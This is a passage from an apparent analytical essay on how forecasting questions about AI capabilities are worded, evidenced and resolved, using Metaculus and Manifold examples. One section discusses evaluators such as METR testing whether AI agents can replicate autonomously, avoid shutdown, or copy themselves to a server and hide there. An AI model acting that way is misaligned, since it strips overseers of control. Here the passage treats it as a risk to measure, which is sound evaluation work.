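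- a system has done it
- somebody has publicly reported that a system did it.

The dungeon game NetHack is an example of how the dates can differ. OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). On 21 September, an agent running on that model won NetHack on its third attempt (Kenny, *An LLM Beat NetHack*, 2026). The answer to a question about when an AI could win is therefore 3 September at the latest, and probably earlier, because OpenAI had the model before releasing it. The answer is 21 September if the question is about when an AI did win. The public report has the same date only because Kenny wrote about the win that day.

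With a deadline of 15 September, the "could" version would therefore resolve Yes and the other two No. But nobody had the evidence for that Yes at the time, so a resolver would have had to guess, or wait for a later success and infer that the agent could already have done it by the deadline.

Two Manifold questions about AGI, included here for comparison, differ on whether untested ability counts. *AGI When?* resolves to the year in which a system exists that is "capable of passing" a demanding Turing test, in which judges chat with people and a machine and try to identify the machine. The creator of *In what year will we have AGI?* was inclined not to count an AI that could qualify in principle until it met the explicit criteria. A trader had pointed out that, under this approach, a year in which nobody tries to meet the criteria looks the same as a year in which no AI could.

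The "could" standard can also effectively extend a deadline. Traders in Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* discussed a wording under which the "technical capability" had to exist at the end of 2025. One trader thought it fair to test a new model on the latest contest's problems, provided the model had not seen them. Under that approach, an AI finished in December could earn a gold medal for a contest held in July.

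### Two questions about general AI

Metaculus' two best-known AI questions, both opened in 2020, mix these standards. The weaker one comes from Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, whose full title adds "tested, and publicly announced". Under its older title, Metaculus' *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020), it sets four conditions. One AI system must:

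- reliably pass a Turing test of the type that would win the silver medal of the Loebner Prize, a chatbot contest
- score at least 90% on a robust set of Winograd schemas, which test whether a reader can tell what an ambiguous pronoun refers to
- reach the 75th percentile on the maths section of the SAT, an American university entrance exam, from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data
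- learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from the screen and the standard controls, and explore all 24 rooms, in the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play.

The stronger question asks for more, according to a copy in Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*. Its system must:

- pass a two-hour Turing test in which judges may send text, images and audio and try hard to unmask the machine
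- assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari racing car, or something equivalent, from instructions written for people
- average 90% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects, with at least 75% in each
- solve 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a set of programming problems, with its first answer to each.

Both questions require a "unified" system rather than a bundle of specialised programs. For example, the system should be able to explain its reasoning on an exam question or describe what it sees while playing or assembling.

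Either question can resolve through a direct demonstration or a "confident credible statement by its developers" that an existing system can meet the conditions. The second route allows a question to resolve based on what a system could do, even though the titles ask for a tested system. The resolution date is the first day somebody publicly described the system and its capabilities. If judges decided in 2027 that GPT-6 Astra qualifies, the date might therefore be 3 September 2026. It would be later if "its capabilities" means the specific abilities listed in the question and OpenAI had not described them all by then.

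The stronger question's text has also changed. The version above can't be the original from 2020, since it mentions a "circa-2021" model car and a programming benchmark published in 2021. By March 2026, a copy on Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* no longer included the 75% minimum for each MMLU subject. The reason is unknown, but if a test's answer key has enough mistakes in one subject, even a perfect system could miss such a minimum.

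### Which conditions has an AI met?

| Question | Condition | State of the evidence in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker | Loebner-type Turing test | The contest has lapsed, and nobody is known to have run an agreed equivalent |
| Weaker | Winograd schemas | Generally accepted as met |
| Weaker | SAT maths | Score generally accepted as met; limit on training data unverified |
| Weaker | Montezuma's Revenge | No known run that meets the exact condition |
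| Stronger | Two-hour Turing test | No known run |
| Stronger | Model car | No known attempt |
| Stronger | MMLU | Average met |
| Stronger | APPS | Developers rarely report scores on it any more |
| Both | One unified system | No known test of all the conditions together |

The Loebner Prize last ran in 2019, and no chatbot ever won the silver medal. Metaculus resolved its question *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* as Ambiguous. The median forecast, from five forecasters, was July 2031. The weaker general-AI question can still be resolved without the contest because it requires only a test "of the type" that would win the medal. But somebody has to recruit judges and decide how long they may talk and how many the machine must fool.

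People disagree about how hard this Turing test would be to pass. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) argued that it was the hardest of the four conditions because it was the only one in which people try to make the AI fail. A trader in Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* called it "beyond trivial". Another noted that a very capable system might still be bad at pretending to be a person, so failing the test would not show much about its general ability.

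The SAT condition has a different problem, because modern language models have probably been trained on many SAT exams. A trader in the same market doubted that anyone would remove the exams from the training data just to satisfy Metaculus. Outsiders can easily check a model's score but not its training data, so the high scores people cite do not establish that any model met the condition as written.

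People most often describe the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge as the last unmet condition. In February 2026, Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, counted three of the four conditions as met, all but the Atari game, according to Blockchain News. A blog post, *Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games*, had already judged the Atari condition satisfied "per its original intention" after testing Operator, an early OpenAI agent that could use a web browser.

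That test was much easier than the real game. The author used a language model to make a simple platform game that Operator could see clearly. Operator got stuck on a ladder until the author told Operator that it was moving and should keep pressing "up". The author concedes that Operator would struggle with the exact challenge. The author also lists a two-hour Turing test among the weaker question's conditions and considers it long since passed, but that test belongs to the stronger question.

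By late 2026 there was far better evidence from other games. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic's model Fable finished Pokémon FireRed in about 50 hours of play in June. The Tom's Hardware article *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model autonomously completes Portal in 24 hours* reports that the run cost $571. At the same hourly rate, 100 hours would cost about $2,400, so money is unlikely to be stopping anyone from trying Montezuma's Revenge.

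Success at these games makes success at Montezuma's Revenge quite likely, but does not prove it. Pokémon and NetHack give the player unlimited time to choose a move, while a badly timed jump in Montezuma's Revenge is fatal. A tester could pause the game while the model thinks. The phrase "equivalent of" 100 hours seems to permit this, because it suggests counting game time rather than clock time.

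There is much less evidence for the model car condition. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a November test in which language models controlled a simulated humanoid in ten household and industrial tasks. Each language model practised a task five times, kept only its notes and code, and then faced ten new scenes. The same organisation had previewed a test with physical robot arms a month earlier. Building a detailed model car from a kit requires fine handling of real parts over many steps, so even a perfect score in the simulation would not settle whether this condition is met.

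### Better AI, later forecasts

Neither question appears to have resolved by December 2026. The last known forecasts come from a Metaculus listing between July and October of that year, when both questions were open.

| Date of forecast | Median for the weaker question | Median for the stronger question |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | June 2033 |
| March 2026 | Not known | September 2032 |
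| July to October 2026 | 3 September 2027 | 8 November 2030 |

The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* reported a median of January 2026 for the weaker question. AI then improved a great deal, yet the median date in the latest listing was about 20 months later than that. Forecasters may have overestimated progress on the remaining conditions. They may also have learned that nobody was in a hurry to run the tests, in which case the date partly reflects how long they expect it to take before someone does.

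Another Metaculus question gives some support to the second explanation. *When will AI be able to learn to play Montezuma's Revenge* (2021) allows only 30 minutes of learning, not 100 hours. In November 2025 its median was 29 April 2026, about a year and a half earlier than the weaker general-AI question's median the month before. If its other terms are similar, forecasters did not expect the game to delay the general-AI question's resolution. However, it had only 62 forecasters, compared with about 1,700 for the general-AI question, so the two medians reflect different groups.

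In the latest listing, forecasters gave the weaker question a 25% chance of resolving to a date before 23 September 2026. That date was at most three months away and may already have passed. Forecasters can reasonably give past dates some probability, because the question can resolve to the day a system was announced even if judges accept the system only later.

If OpenAI published one sentence confidently confirming that GPT-6 Astra can meet all four of Metaculus' conditions, administrators would have grounds to resolve the weaker question, even if nobody had seen a run. What OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said when the model was released falls short of that. He said he personally believed the company had reached artificial general intelligence, but Axios reports that he left users to decide whether the model met the definition, and he did not discuss the four conditions.

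A question that can resolve on expert opinion without a test is easy to settle, but the answer can easily be wrong. The weak-AGI market was supposed to resolve Yes if AI had met the conditions and industry experts agreed. Its creator, VictorLi, said it could resolve Yes even if nobody had attempted the Turing test, as long as VictorLi and most experts thought the system qualified. One trader compared asking industry experts about AI to asking a car salesman about a car. VictorLi expected weak AGI to arrive in time but bet No, doubting that experts would recognise it. The last known price was 29%, and the outcome is unknown.

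### A coding question that outlived its test

The coding condition in the stronger question closely resembles the one in Metaculus' *When will an AI be able to solve over 80% of competition-level* (2021), which asks about coding problems that an AI solves "on its first try". The 2021 question opened on 18 June, about a month after researchers published APPS, which has a category called "competition-level". Judging by the date and the vocabulary, APPS is probably the intended test.

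In July 2025 the question was still open, and the median forecast from 140 forecasters was 5 April 2027. A quarter of the probability was on dates before 21 July 2025, so some of them probably thought an AI had already done it. No later outcome is known.

Two months later, OpenAI reported that its models had solved all 12 problems from the world finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest, 11 of them on the first submission. Those problems are among the hardest that student programmers face. An AI that can solve them seems very unlikely to fail four-fifths of an older and mostly easier set, or even one-fifth of it.

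The result still might not resolve the question. If the criteria name APPS, somebody has to run APPS, and developers prefer newer tests whose problems are less likely to be in the training data. If the criteria allow any competition, 12 problems are a small sample. An AI with a true success rate of exactly 80% would get at least 11 right about 27% of the time. OpenAI's models also wrote several candidate programs for each problem before choosing one to submit, and the question's title doesn't make clear whether that counts as a "first try". The question was scheduled to end in 2081, so nobody was under pressure to decide.

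Benchmarks settle many questions while people still use them. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares forecasts with final scores on five of them. But Epoch AI later raised the best result on OSWorld, a test of computer use, from 66.3% to 72.6%, which would have changed the answer to a question with a 70% threshold from No to Yes. In a 2026 case, Metaculus' *What will be the highest scores in these AI benchmarks*, administrators resolved three parts with a number and annulled the part on FrontierMath's hardest problems.

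A model's score also depends on how testers connect it to the benchmark. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives a score of 62.7% with the organisation's standard set-up and 99.9% with another. A question that requires "at least 90% on ARC-AGI-3" could therefore resolve as yes or no, so its criteria need to name the set-up.

### What an accepted paper proves

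Tests can be missing for research too. Conferences judge papers anyway, but somebody has to submit the paper, and in the journal case from Dillon's review nobody had.

In 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI submitted three AI-written papers to a workshop at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, with the organisers' agreement. The company said one scored high enough to be accepted, and that it withdrew that paper before publication, as planned. A question that required a published paper would have resolved No, while one that required reviewers' approval would probably have resolved Yes.

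The approval is good evidence that an AI can write a paper that passes for competent research. It is weaker evidence of research ability, because reviewers seldom repeat the experiments, and workshops have lower standards than the main conference. Sakana AI put the acceptance rate for such workshops at 60–70%. Its record of one in three was below that range, but three papers are too few to conclude much.

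People at the company also chose the three papers from a larger number that the system had produced. A question about whether an AI can do research alone would have to require the rejected papers as well as the accepted one. A question about whether the findings are true should require somebody to reproduce them, and acceptance would be neither necessary nor sufficient.

### Relying on one evaluator

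Question writers can instead name an organisation whose job is to test AI. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) describes a project that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in April and May 2023 with 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them forecasters with excellent records. By the end, the median worried participant gave a 20% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the median sceptic gave 0.12%. The participants looked for questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds.

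One of the strongest questions was whether METR "or a similar group" would find that AI had developed dangerous capabilities, such as replicating autonomously and avoiding shutdown. A Yes would influence the sceptics, who distrusted theoretical arguments but would respond to real demonstrations. A No would reassure the worried group, since AI would have advanced for years without these abilities becoming apparent. The effect would be modest, because even one of the project's best questions was expected to close only about 5% of the gap between the groups.

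Naming METR has several advantages. It has studied this subject since before the project began, and its 2023 tests of four agents were an early attempt to measure agents' ability to replicate. A published finding also has a date and an author, so the resolver doesn't have to interpret scattered demonstrations. Most importantly, both groups cared what the evaluator would find.

But an evaluator can report only on systems it has tested. METR might lose access to the strongest models, run out of money or turn to other risks. Say a forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that some AI will have the ability by 2030, and the evaluator never raises a false alarm. If the evaluator would detect and report the ability 90% of the time, a No lowers the forecaster's probability to 9%. If the rate is 40%, a No lowers it only to 37.5%. A No should therefore reassure the worried group only if the evaluator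 kept testing for the ability.

The words "or a similar group" make the question less dependent on one organisation. METR, for example, was called ARC Evals at the time of the project. But the wording also creates a new dispute about which groups are similar. A company that tests its own model has an interest in the result, and a university team might use a much easier test. An agent that copies itself to a server somebody has prepared has achieved far less than one that earns the money for the server and hides there. A question writer could name three acceptable evaluators, describe the minimum test and require at least one of them to publish a result, positive or negative, for the question to count.

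### What to accept, and what to do without it

For a question about whether an AI can do a task, these kinds of evidence are in order of preference:

1. **An independent run of the stated test, with a full record.** The tester should have no stake in the outcome and should report failed attempts.
2. **A run by the developer or an enthusiast that outsiders can inspect.** Kenny's NetHack game belongs here, because it took place on a public server that keeps its own record.
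3. **A result on a different test that is clearly harder.** The criteria should say in advance which tests may substitute for the original.
4. **A developer's specific statement that its system passed.** It should cover every condition and say when the run took place.
5. **Experts' opinion that a system could pass.** This is a last resort, and only for a question that openly asks about capability.

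A binary question also needs a default resolution in case nothing on the list appears. The safest default is No, which satisfies Metaculus' rule on imbalanced outcomes. The title should then be about whether somebody will demonstrate the ability, so that readers don't mistake the question for one about what AI could do.

Manifold's *Will pre-2026 AI out-forecast the Metaculus community?*, another comparison case, has a different default. If no AI has succeeded and no negative result has come out in the last quarter of 2025, the market resolves to its creator's probability that an existing AI could beat the community with four months of one engineer's time. The creator promised not to trade. This default keeps the question about capability and avoids treating a lack of evidence as failure, but it makes traders forecast one person's opinion. It also cannot work on Metaculus, where binary questions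 have no percentage outcomes.

The default should also cover late reports, for example by accepting any run completed before the deadline and published within three months after it. A question that asks for a date also needs an end date, preferably within a decade rather than in 2081 or 2200, and a stated outcome if no qualifying run has appeared by then. If the test costs a few thousand dollars, as one on Montezuma's Revenge probably would, the platform could also promise to pay for it.

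## Choosing who decides a disputed question

Two people can watch the same agent do the same work and disagree about whether it worked "reliably". More evidence may not settle the disagreement, so the outcome depends on who decides. That could be the platform's staff, the question's creator, the person whose prediction inspired the question, a panel of experts, the traders or an AI system.

On Metaculus, staff decide disputed questions by default. They cost the question's creator nothing, have less reason than a trader to want a particular answer, and remain available if the creator loses interest. But they handle subjects from epidemics to spaceflight, so they may know little about coding agents. They are also busy, and Metaculus asks users not to remind them about the same overdue question more than once a week.

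Staff who keep to the text will also leave some questions unscored. One Metaculus question was about whether Facebook would introduce a feature before 2026 that explained its news feed recommendations. The author didn't know that Facebook had done so before the question opened, and the question resolved as Ambiguous. A question about agents could fail the same way if a company turned out to have built the agent before the question opened.

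### The creator as judge

In *Will AI agents be able to regularly code small features for us*, James Grugett, a co-founder of Manifold, gave agents a year to become useful on Manifold's own code. He had tried an agent on the site the day before, and it had failed. The market closed on 2 July 2025, so it opened in about July 2024 and is a comparison case.

The question would resolve Yes if Grugett could describe a change in about a paragraph, have the agent submit the code, and accept it after leaving only a few comments. This had to take less than 30 minutes and work "fairly reliably". When a trader asked whether "fairly reliably" meant 75%, 90% or 98% of the time, Grugett chose 90%.

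Within months, Grugett was building his own coding agent. A trader objected that this "wildly changes the odds", because he or she had expected the market to be about general agents from other companies. Grugett promised to try to make the standard stricter if his agent proved especially good at Manifold's code. That made an unfair Yes less likely, but it also meant that the standard could change while people were betting.

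There was a second conflict of interest. A trader called ian, who worked at Manifold, was the largest holder of Yes shares and planned to film a test. Another trader, who had a lot at stake, wanted Grugett or some other third party to judge instead, and ian agreed. Manifold's staff still tried agents on the site, and these are the trials that people described in the comments:

| Change | Agent | What happened |
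|---|---|---|
| An unnamed change to Manifold | Not stated | Two prompts and about ten minutes, but an error remained after half an hour because the staff had stopped paying attention |
| A filter for small bets in the list of trades | Cursor | A good start in five minutes, finished in under 20 after one more request |
| A way for moderators to delete spam comments | Cursor | One prompt, about five minutes of work by the agent and up to ten of testing; roughly 200 lines across nine files |
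| A new agent template for Grugett's company | Claude Code | Finished; no time given |

Grugett ran the last trial himself after the market closed, and chose Claude Code as the best agent other than his own. He resolved the market Yes on 4 July 2025. One trader thought an agent template sounded more like a snippet of code than a feature. Grugett agreed that the answer wasn't obviously Yes, and pointed to the spam-comment change, which ian had posted. The trader then accepted that several examples were complete features.

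Grugett made the decision, but part of the evidence came from the person with the most to gain. The damage was limited because the code was public and anyone could check what the agent had changed, but outsiders couldn't check how the staff had chosen their examples or whether they had tried others.

Four trials also provide little evidence of a 90% success rate. Even if all four count as successes, they rule out only rates below about 47% at 95% confidence. Grugett's experience with coding agents went far beyond these trials, and he wrote that the agents were "consistently successful" at small features after one or two rounds of feedback. That may well have been true, but traders had to rely on his account.

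Grugett conceded that people could make a case for either answer and said he had to choose between Yes and No, but he could have chosen a percentage, as Mizrahi had in the market on front-ends. A percentage would have reflected Grugett's doubts, though traders who expected a Yes or No might have liked it even less.

A question's creator can be appointed for free and usually knows what the question was for. But creators can lose interest, change jobs or acquire a stake in the answer. Here, the creator changed jobs and acquired a stake within a year. The 334 traders had some warning, since one of them had predicted a "controversial" resolution long before the market closed.

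### Asking the person who made the prediction

Richard Ngo also predicted that neural networks would do better than most peer reviewers by the end of 2025. Jacob Pfau created a Manifold market on this prediction, *Neural nets will out-perform researchers on peer review by end of 2025*. He planned to ask Ngo in January 2026 whether it had come true and to resolve the market to his answer. The comparison would be with the median reviewer for a recent ICLR, the machine-learning conference.

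Asking Ngo takes only a message, and because he knows what he meant, it avoids the guessing about an author's intention that caused trouble for the question on AIs that program AIs. But he may not know whether his prediction came true. He had suggested two tests. In one, senior conference organisers would rate anonymous reviews for helpfulness. In the other, researchers would measure whether people spot a known flaw in a paper more easily with an AI's review or a human's. Nobody was assigned to run either test for the market, so Ngo might have had to answer from general impressions.

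The two tests could easily give different results. Jacy, a trader, compared reviewing to looking for bombs at an airport, where a machine that always reports "no bomb" is right almost every time but useless. Suppose two papers in 100 have a serious hidden flaw, and an AI writes more helpful reviews of the other 98 but misses both flaws. It would pass the first test but fail the second. Pfau thought the plain meaning was a comparison with ordinary reviewers on ordinary papers, but was willing to accept Ngo's reading.

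If Ngo thought AI was ahead on one ability and behind on the other, the market would resolve to 50%. A trader who had paid 73 mana for 100 Yes shares would get 50 back and lose 23. This rule treats the two abilities as equally important, which Jacy would probably dispute, but traders knew it in advance.

The human standard was also becoming less clear. ICLR (2026) collected 76,139 reviews from 18,054 reviewers for that year's conference and reported that the use of language models in peer review had grown, so the median reviewer might be a person using AI. One commenter suggested using the latest year in which humans did the reviewing, but that year is hard to identify. Another cited an estimate that language models had altered between 6.5% and 16.9% of the sentences in reviews at leading conferences a year earlier.

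If Ngo didn't respond, Pfau would resolve the market to a percentage matching Pfau's own belief. This became contentious after Pfau called a preprint about AI reviewers "strong evidence" and became the second-largest holder of Yes shares. Jacy, who also had a large position, thought this could mislead new users into making bad bets. Pfau answered that the decision was Ngo's, and promised to sell the shares before resolving the market if Ngo didn't respond and the price was between 20% and 80%.

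The promise helps, but it leaves two gaps. First, at a price of 85%, Pfau could keep the shares and still choose the percentage. With 1,000 Yes shares, choosing 95% instead of 75% would be worth 200 mana. Second, selling first does not remove the advantage of knowing the answer. A creator who privately intends to resolve to 40% can sell Yes shares at 73% to traders who don't know this. There is no sign that Pfau meant to do either, but people wouldn't need to trust a creator on this if the creator never traded.

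The last known price on Manifold was 73%, recorded on an unknown date while the market was still open. The market's outcome and whether Ngo answered are also unknown.

The creator of the market on Ngo's prediction about white-collar tasks handled the same problem more simply. They promised not to trade, invited people to submit tasks that AI could not do, and allowed 48 hours of discussion before resolving the market. A trader in Manifold's *Will there be entry-level AI coders* complained that there was no such discussion there, and said they would have argued for a Yes earlier if vluzko's view had been clear.

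When two people have made opposing predictions, it matters which of them can declare the result. The Manifold market on AI winning gold at the International Math Olympiad began as a disagreement between the AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky, who put the chance above 16%, and Paul Christiano, who put it below 8%. The market could resolve Yes if either of them acknowledged that an AI had won gold. Christiano's acknowledgement would be more convincing because it would count against his own forecast, but requiring it would have let him block a Yes by refusing to concede.

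Bettors can avoid both problems by naming an outsider. *2025 in AI predictions* records a $1,000 bet between Michael Druggan and Ludwig on whether AI will have produced any interesting mathematical research by the end of 2030, with the mathematician Daniel Litt as judge. The bettors have not said what happens if Litt is unavailable or declines to answer.

### Panels and a shared dictionary

If a panel has three experts who each independently have an 80% chance of judging a question correctly, the majority will be right about 90% of the time (0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2). The gain over a single expert disappears if they all make the same mistake, which is likely if they share an employer or the criteria mislead them in the same way.

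In *AI Forecasting Infrastructure*, Terraform and Goldhaber introduced the AI Forecasting Resolution Council, a panel for the whole field, together with a dictionary of AI terms and a database of 76 questions. The council's members were volunteers with technical expertise in AI, and any forecasting project could send them a question. The organisation Parallel Forecast would run the process and choose among requests if there were too many. The council could have any number of members, because the organisers could pick the voters for each verdict at random.

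The council was meant for four kinds of question:

- **Untested abilities.** Could somebody have built a champion at the board game Othello with the technology of 2020, even if nobody bothered to?
- **Replaced tests.** If researchers move to a new version of a game, is a result on it equivalent to one on the old version?
- **Disputed terms.** How much built-in knowledge can a system have before it no longer learns from first principles?
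- **Judgements of value.** How plausible will a research plan seem to a chosen expert in three years?

For the Othello case, the organisers proposed requiring the experts to be more than 95% confident that someone who ran the experiment with stated resources would succeed. This would let a question measure progress in AI without also measuring people's interest in running a test, as the Montezuma's Revenge question does. The experts would still have to estimate a result that nobody had seen.

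The dictionary was an open collection of standard definitions that question writers could use instead of writing their own. This takes less work than a panel because one definition can serve hundreds of questions. However, a definition can protect forecasters only if the question writer adopts it before they start forecasting. Applying a dictionary's definition of "unaided" years later would change the question as much as any other late clarification.

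There is little sign that people used the council. It started as a trial, and its organisers set up a database for requests and verdicts, but no verdict is known. None of the disputed Metaculus and Manifold questions covered so far appears to have gone to it. The volunteers may have had little time, or few people may have known about the service. The council also has no authority over a question whose text never mentions one.

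Metaculus gives a resolution council the authority to decide a question by naming the council in the criteria. It reserves these councils for questions that it thinks could be among the most important 1% on the site. If a member is unavailable, Metaculus can appoint a replacement. This matters for long questions, because a member with a 5% chance of becoming unavailable each year has about a 40% chance of becoming unavailable within ten years. The replacement may read the question differently, so forecasters also have to consider how someone not yet chosen might interpret it.

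A council can make more questions answerable, but sometimes only by changing what they are about. In 2023, researchers compiled a long list of questions about AI and recommended that the grant-maker Open Philanthropy use them in forecasting and research projects. They marked some as fit for a forecasting tournament and others as impossible to resolve with reasonable effort. They called the boundary between the two groups fairly arbitrary, and thought more of the questions would suit Manifold than Metaculus.

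The researchers wrote many of the questions to be resolved by a hypothetical council. They considered a question about the council's best estimate of the computing used in the largest training run suitable for a tournament. But they classed a question about total spending on AI training between 2024 and 2040 as unresolvable, even though a council would estimate that too. They doubted that a council should judge how much a particular training run risked human extinction, because its members wouldn't necessarily know more than the forecasters did.

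A panel deciding a disputed question about agents will learn something forecasters could not have known if it can run a coding agent on 100 tasks. If it only discusses whether agents seem reliable, it will mostly add its members' opinions to everyone else's. Running the agent costs much more, since somebody has to supply the tasks, pay for the runs and check the results.

### Letting traders vote

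Polymarket, where people bet real money, sends disputed outcomes to a vote among holders of a crypto token called UMA, with each vote weighted by the number of tokens held. The platform doesn't need experts, and voters who damage the system's reputation may reduce the value of their own tokens.

That incentive may be too weak when a voter also has a large bet. Suppose someone holds $1 million of tokens and a Yes bet that would pay $5 million. If a false Yes lowered the value of the tokens by 10%, voting for it would cost the holder $100,000 but could earn them $5 million. Barring people from voting on markets they have bet in would help, if the platform could identify who owned each account.

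*Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree* (Dina, 2026) describes a dispute over whether an interim agreement counted as "permanent" peace. The following month, *Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines* (Vigna, 2026) reported on a lawsuit alleging that Polymarket's process for deciding outcomes was open to manipulation. The lawsuit doesn't establish that anyone manipulated a vote. The peace market shows that one unclear word can cause a dispute even when $345 million is at stake, and "reliably" in a question about AI agents would be at least as vague as "permanent".

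Play-money markets attract less manipulation, but most of the people who care enough to vote on a disputed question there have already bet on it. Many will have read the criteria with their own position in mind.

### Automated writing and judging

People already ask AI systems to settle such questions informally. *Hurtling through 2026* mentions that two models, Sol and Fable, agreed that one of the author's forecasts had clearly not come true yet, and someone in the entry-level coder dispute appealed to three chatbots. Neither case shows how often such judges are right.

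Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), from the forecasting company FutureSearch, measured this on a large scale in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*. They first had AI agents write the questions, starting from 2,500 news articles and company revenue forecasts. One agent searched the web and proposed up to seven rough questions from each, and another added precise criteria. This produced 14,073 questions.

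Other agents then graded each question on its quality, its clarity and whether an AI could resolve it. Only questions with the top grade on all three were kept. Removing duplicates left 1,499 questions, which were due to resolve between mid-October and the end of December 2025.

In January 2026, three agents running on Gemini 3 Pro researched each outcome, one with different instructions from the other two. They disagreed on 131 questions, and an agent running on Claude Opus 4.5 then gave another opinion. When two of the three agreed, Opus sided with them about three-quarters of the time. The system resolved 436 questions Yes and 1,058 No, and annulled five.

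An expert forecaster then checked 100 questions chosen at random and found that the system had made four errors: one false Yes, one false No, and two answers to questions it should have annulled. Adding one imaginary error and one imaginary success to the sample gives an estimated error rate of (4 + 1)/(100 + 2), or 4.9%, with a 95% interval from 1.6% to 9.8%.

The expert thought three of the 100 questions needed annulment, which gives an estimate of 3.9% by the same method and is the basis for the claim that about 96% of the questions were unambiguous. Bosse and colleagues compare the 3.9% with a historical annulment rate of about 8% on Metaculus. But their questions ran for less than three months, while many Metaculus questions run for years, which leaves more time for problems to arise. A separate group of forecasters rejected 12 of 149 questions, or 8%, as ambiguous or otherwise flawed.

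The expert took an average of 13 minutes to check each question carefully, even with AI assistance, so resolving all 1,499 questions that way would have taken about 325 hours.

### Could an AI judge "reliably"?

These results are good evidence that AI can resolve clear questions about public events. They probably don't apply to disputes about words like "reliably". The sample was mostly about policy, markets, diplomacy, courts and sport, and none of its 12 topics was AI. The filter was also designed to remove vague questions before the judges saw them. Marcus's question about "bug-free" programs would have needed the top grade for clarity to be included.

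All three annulments happened because data was missing. A US government shutdown had stopped one source from collecting it, and the sources named in the other two questions didn't publish it. The study therefore shows little about what an AI does when the data is available but two readings of a word give different answers.

The judges also seemed too willing to answer. The system identified only one of the three questions that needed annulment. The Gemini agents would not have annulled any of the 1,499 questions, because they tended to accept search results without checking whether the criteria allowed the source. When the criteria use the word "reliably", the right decision may often be that the text doesn't settle the question, so being too willing to answer could do more harm.

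Agreement between several AI judges is only limited reassurance, because their verdicts can depend on their instructions. The two Gemini agents with identical instructions disagreed with each other on 70 questions, but each disagreed with the third, which had different instructions, on 100 or more. If changing the instructions makes that much difference on clear questions, someone who wants a Yes could try several prompts and publish the verdict they like.

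Questions about agents also depend on evidence that AI judges have difficulty with. Bosse and colleagues had trouble with facts held in searchable databases, and with showing that an event did not happen when few people would have reported it. A company's private record of failed attempts is even harder to obtain.

A fair test of an AI judge would use old disputes in which several people had judged the evidence separately. Researchers could give the AI the same record without the outcome, vary the wording of its instructions, and compare its answers with the range of human judgments. If the people split evenly, there would be no correct answer to score, but a good judge should at least identify the question as contested.

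AI may be more useful before forecasting starts than in deciding disputes. An agent that grades draft questions for clarity could flag a vague word such as "reliably" while the question's creator can still replace it with a number of tasks and a pass mark.

### Dividing the work

The criteria can guard against the likely weaknesses of whichever judge the question uses:

| Judge | Main cost | What to write into the criteria |
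|---|---|---|
| Platform staff | Delays | A technical adviser whom staff can consult on disputed terms |
| Creator | Time to run a fair test | No trading by the creator, 48 hours of discussion, and a named substitute |
| Predictor | A message, if they answer | A date by which they must reply, and a rule for silence that doesn't depend on a trader |
| Expert panel | Several experts' time, plus any tests | Members' financial interests, and how to replace anyone who leaves |
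| Traders' vote | Little, until there is a dispute | No votes from people who have bet on the outcome |
| AI system | Computing, and people to check a sample | The model, instructions and permitted sources, with a person deciding if repeated runs disagree |

Different people can handle different parts of resolving a question. Pfau could have asked Ngo what the peer-review prediction meant before anyone traded, when the answer would have helped every forecaster and Ngo had no result to defend. An independent group could then have run the two tests on papers from a named conference. Pfau or Manifold's staff would only have had to compare the results with a written standard.

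## Scoring forecasts when some questions never resolve

A forecaster's track record includes only resolved questions. Many questions about AI agents never resolve, and leaving them out can change how good the forecasters look.

| Question | Opened | Last known forecast | Outcome | Term in dispute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grugett: small features | About July 2024 (comparison case) | 93%, mid-2025 | Yes | "fairly reliably" |
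| Manifold: entry-level coders | About 2022 | Not known | No | "entry-level" |
| Manifold: white-collar computer tasks | March 2023 or later | Not known | No | "all" |
| Metaculus: programs that write programs | 31 December 2016 | Median of 16 November 2026 | 7 July 2021 | "write programs for us" |
| LordNPython: 50,000-line programs | 13 June 2023 | Median of 28 July 2026 | Annulled | "working" |
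| Manifold: web front-end | Not known | Not known | 25% | "80% success rate" |
| Metaculus: AIs that program AIs | About 2017 | Median of 4 April 2028 | Open in November 2025 | "from scratch" |
| Metaculus: competition-level coding | 18 June 2021 | Median of 5 April 2027 | Open in July 2025 | "first try" |
| Metaculus: 10,000 lines without a bug | 2022 or later | 95% | Open in November 2025 | "reliably", "bug-free" |
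| Manifold: the same with fewer demands | 2022 or later | 80% | Open in July 2025 | "reasonably" |
| Anthony: coding of described rules | Not known | 63% | Closed but unresolved in October 2024 | "described" |
| Manifold: operating system | Not known | 2033 | Open in October 2025 | "oversight" |
| Metaculus: "Go make $1 million" | 26 April 2024 (comparison case) | 16.3%, January 2025; 13%, November 2025 | Open in November 2025 | "make $1 million" |
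| Manifold: website from a prompt | By March 2023 | 14%, December 2024 | Not known | "can" |
| Manifold: whole apps | March 2023 or later | 29%, November 2025 | Not known | "alone" |
| Manifold: peer review | March 2023 or later | 70%, May 2025; 73%, date unknown | Not known | "out-perform" |
| Manifold: $1 million in net income | July 2023 or later | 15%, June 2026 | Not known | "net income" |
| Manifold: refactoring | Possibly 2024 (comparison case) | 30%, August 2025 | Not known | "very high average reliability" |

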